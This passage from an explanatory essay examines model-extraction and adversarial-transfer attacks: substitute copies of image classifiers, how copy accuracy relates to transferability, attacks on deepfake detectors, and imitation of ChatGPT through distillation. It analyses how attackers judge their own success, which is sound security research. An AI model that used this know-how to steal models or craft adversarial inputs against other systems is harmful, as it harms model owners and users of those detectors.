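The copy that started from hand-drawn digits was 14 points less accurate, but its transferability was less than 6 points lower. An attacker with only the drawings could not have measured its 67% accuracy, because that requires MNIST images, but could have measured its transferability by querying the target.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The hand-drawn set grew to 6,400 images over six rounds of doubling, while the same doubling would have taken the MNIST set to 9,600, so the MNIST set's larger size may explain some of its advantage. Papernot and colleagues also made the adversarial examples for both copies from MNIST test images. The experiment therefore shows that unfamiliar training images can produce a useful copy, but it doesn't test how well altered hand-drawn digits would fool the target.

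### Does a more accurate copy fool the target more often?

In a second experiment, Papernot and colleagues used three copies of a classifier that recognizes 43 kinds of traffic sign to make adversarial examples against the original. Two copies were 71.42% accurate and the third was 60.12% accurate, but the third's adversarial examples fooled the original about as often as the others' did, or more often. They concluded that there is "no strong correlation between substitute accuracy and transferability".

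The claim that a copy's accuracy hardly affects transferability rests on only three copies, and the paper's own results for handwritten digits suggest otherwise. Nine copies with different designs were trained against one target, and their final accuracies ranged from 69% to 83% and their transferabilities from 43% to 76%. The correlation between the two, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.88. The most accurate copy transferred best, and the three least accurate transferred worst. Nine copies of one target can't establish a general rule, and the designs themselves may explain the pattern, since removing the layers specialised for images caused the largest drop in transferability.

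Accuracy early in training would have been a poor guide to the final results. After two rounds, the design that finished best on both measures had the lowest accuracy of the nine, at 30.50%. An attacker who kept only the most accurate designs at that point would have dropped it.

Attackers can also measure the robustness of their own models, or how well the models resist adversarial examples. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranks 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness and tests whether a model's robustness predicts how well adversarial examples made on it fool the others. Across nine attacks, the correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, so an attacker could not rely on robustness to choose which model to make examples on.

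Many studies of these attacks report only transferability, so Oliynyk and colleagues leave those studies out of their comparison. They recommend measuring accuracy and fidelity too, because a copy made to fool the target might also be a good replacement for it.

### Success on the copy overstates success on the target

Altered images usually fool the copy more often than they fool the target, so an attacker who can't query the target and tests only on the copy would usually overestimate the attack's success. In the traffic-sign experiment, altered images fooled the copies at least 98.98% of the time but fooled the target only 64% to 69% of the time.

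Newer attacks can show the same gap. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) describes a baseline attack that alters images to fool four networks at once. It succeeded at least 99.4% of the time on those four, but only 32% to 68% of the time on four other undefended networks. None of these networks was a stolen copy of another, so an attacker whose copy learned from the target's answers might do better.

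The overestimate arises because the attacker alters each image specifically to make the copy fail. The alteration may exploit a weakness that the target doesn't have. This resembles choosing the best of many candidates by validation score, where the choice itself inflates the winner's score. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) expresses the problem in a form much like the validation-test gap:

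$$\text{Risk on the target} = \text{risk on the attacker's models} + \text{transfer gap}.$$

"Risk" here measures how far an altered image is from fooling the models, so the attacker wants a low risk. The attacker can directly reduce only the first term, and the gap can grow when the target differs greatly from the attacker's models.

A success rate of 99% on the copy can be only about one percentage point too low, so harder images could not make this attacker too pessimistic the way CINIC-10 did.

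### Small alterations may not carry over

Oliynyk and colleagues also measured transferability in their CIFAR-10 study and found scores of only 0% to 16%, even though some of the copies reached a fidelity of over 90%. They suspect that DeepFool, the method they used to make adversarial examples, altered the images too little.

DeepFool looks for a very small change that moves an image just across the boundary between two of the copy's classes. Suppose the copy's boundary is 2.0 units from a picture of a mug and the target's is 2.3 units from it in the same direction. A change of 2.05 units in that direction fools the copy but not the target, while a change of 3 units fools both. The two models could still agree on nearly all ordinary pictures, because few would fall in the narrow space between the boundaries.

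This explanation is plausible, but Oliynyk and colleagues did not test it by repeating the measurement with larger changes to the images. They left transferability out of their comparison with earlier attacks because researchers use different methods and have no agreed limit on how much to alter an image.

Studies differ widely in how much they let an attack change each pixel. Papernot and colleagues' main results allowed changes of up to 30% of a pixel's full range. Serrano and colleagues allowed 9/255, or about 3.5%, after checking by eye which changes stayed imperceptible. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) describes a limit of 16/255 as common, but warns that tests that use it and count any wrong answer as a success can overestimate transferability. It treats 4/255 as overly strict. Comparing Papernot and colleagues' 84% with Oliynyk and colleagues' 16% therefore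 gives little indication of which copy was closer to its target.

### Attackers with different training data

In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) tested attacks in which the attacker's training data, model design or class balance differs from the target's. They collected photographs from Bing and Google for three tasks: telling bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. They trained 72 classifiers, made adversarial examples with each, and tested those examples on the other classifiers for the same task. The attacker's models learned from true labels, not the target's answers, so the results apply only indirectly to stolen copies.

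Attacks suffered most when the attacker's model had a different design from the target's, and some then almost always failed. The effect of the data source is less clear. Alecci and colleagues compared attacks from Bing-trained models on Google-trained ones with the reverse. On images of men and women, attacks on the Google-trained models worked better, but those models were also somewhat less accurate. Both directions involve mismatched data, so the comparison doesn't show how much success an attacker loses by not having the target's data source.

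Class balance also matters. When one class made up only 20% of the training images, attackers could easily make the target misclassify images from that class, but found it extremely hard to make it mistake the majority class for the minority. An attacker who averaged results over equal numbers of images from both classes could therefore overestimate their chances with majority-class images and underestimate them with minority-class images.

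In *DUMB and DUMBer*, Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025) extended this work to models trained to resist adversarial examples. Serrano and colleagues applied it to detectors of deepfakes, which are faked images of people. The next table gives the success rate of their most effective attack. All the detectors were trained on one collection, FaceForensics++, and the second collection, Celeb-DF, supplied only test images.

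| Detector under attack | FaceForensics++ images | Celeb-DF images |
|---|---|---|
| The one used to make the examples | 99.6% | 65.1% |
| A different design | 89.8% | 66.7% |

An attacker who tested an attack on FaceForensics++ images and then used it on images like those in Celeb-DF would overestimate its success, even with an exact copy of the detector. Transferability therefore depends on the test images, just as fidelity does. Serrano and colleagues made their adversarial examples with models that had the same training data as the targets, so their experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that attackers don't need access to the defender's data distribution.

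It is unclear whether harder images make such attacks look better or worse. In Alecci and colleagues' study, attacks transferred best on the hardest task for the classifiers, telling men from women. However, the deepfake detectors were less accurate on unaltered images from Celeb-DF than on those from FaceForensics++, and the attacks succeeded less often on Celeb-DF. Neither result isolates the effect of difficulty, because the first comes from comparing different tasks and the second from comparing two image collections for one task.

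Owners can similarly overestimate a defence if they test it only on familiar images. Serrano and colleagues retrained the detectors on adversarial examples made with several designs. This cut the average success of attacks from other designs from 68.7% to 14.4% on the familiar FaceForensics++ images, but only from 55.8% to 54.1% on Celeb-DF images.

### Imitations of ChatGPT

Copies of language models can also look better on one test than on another. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), researchers further trained GPT-2 and LLaMA language models on ShareGPT-mix, a dataset that includes ChatGPT conversations that users shared online. The base models often failed to follow instructions, but the imitations trained from them stayed on task.

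The researchers asked crowdworkers and the language model GPT-4 to compare the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's, and both often rated the imitations as equal or better. The imitations did less well on automatic tests. Training on more of ChatGPT's answers improved benchmark scores little and sometimes lowered them, while starting from a larger base model improved them steadily. The researchers concluded that the imitations fell short of ChatGPT mainly because their base models were less capable, not because of the data used to train them further.

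### Why approval was an easy test

A rater can quickly see whether an answer is fluent and follows the instruction, but checking whether it is correct may take expertise or research. The imitations had improved at following instructions, so raters probably gave them credit for that and missed many of their remaining weaknesses.

Validation also favored the CIFAR-10 copies trained on generated images, because the test inputs were easy. For the imitation language models, the grading may have been lenient as well. Using a model as the judge did not solve the problem, since GPT-4 also rated the imitations highly.

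Human ratings levelled off quickly as the researchers added more imitation data. The imitations' benchmark scores hardly improved either, so an attacker who stopped collecting answers then would have lost little on those benchmarks. But the attacker would have been wrong to believe that the imitation had nearly caught up with ChatGPT.

The ratings were more useful for choosing a base model. Larger models had better ratings and better benchmark scores, so an attacker who followed the ratings would have made a sensible choice.

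An attacker who wants to copy only one skill from a language model is in a position closer to someone copying an image classifier. Suppose a company uses a language model to sort customers' messages into ten categories. The attacker can estimate fidelity on held-out messages, and the error in that estimate will depend on how those messages differ from the company's own. A copy could sort messages well and still be far worse than the original at everything else, so its sorting score would poorly predict its general ability.

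### Where the comparison with image classifiers breaks down

Fidelity is hard to define for open-ended answers because two correct explanations may share no sentences, and two similar ones may differ in a crucial number. Someone has to decide whether the answers agree, and a lenient judge can make the score too high even when the attacker has the right questions.

A general-purpose language model also has no single test set that represents all its uses. A copy might match the original on summaries and fail on mathematics. An average over both would overestimate the copy's accuracy for a customer who needs mathematics and underestimate it for one who needs summaries. The size of the gap therefore depends on what each customer asks.

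Someone copying a language model has one advantage over someone copying a private image classifier. Many benchmarks are public, so the attacker can test the copy and the original on the same questions without the owner's data. But if those questions or close variants were in the copy's training data, the score could reflect memorisation. New questions that match the intended use would be a safer test.

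The base model matters more here too. Pre-training also helped the image copies, but a language model may already be able to do much of the target's job before it sees any of the target's answers. A high score therefore doesn't show that the copying worked. To measure what the answers added, one can score the base model first and calculate

$$\text{Share of the gap closed} = \frac{\text{copy's score} - \text{base model's score}}{\text{target's score} - \text{base model's score}}.$$

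Suppose the target scores 85% on a benchmark, the base model 60% and the copy 62%. Training on the target's answers closes 8% of the gap between the base model and the target. With a stronger base model that scores 80% and a copy that scores 82%, it closes 40%. The second copy is nearly as good as the target, but the answers added only 2 points in both cases.

The 2023 results are a poor guide to copies made today because GPT-2 and LLaMA are old models, and the same experiments suggest that a stronger base would produce a better imitation. Anthropic's 2026 figures on distillation are more recent, but they don't show how much the accused companies' models improved. To measure that, someone would have to train the same base model with and without the collected answers and compare the results.
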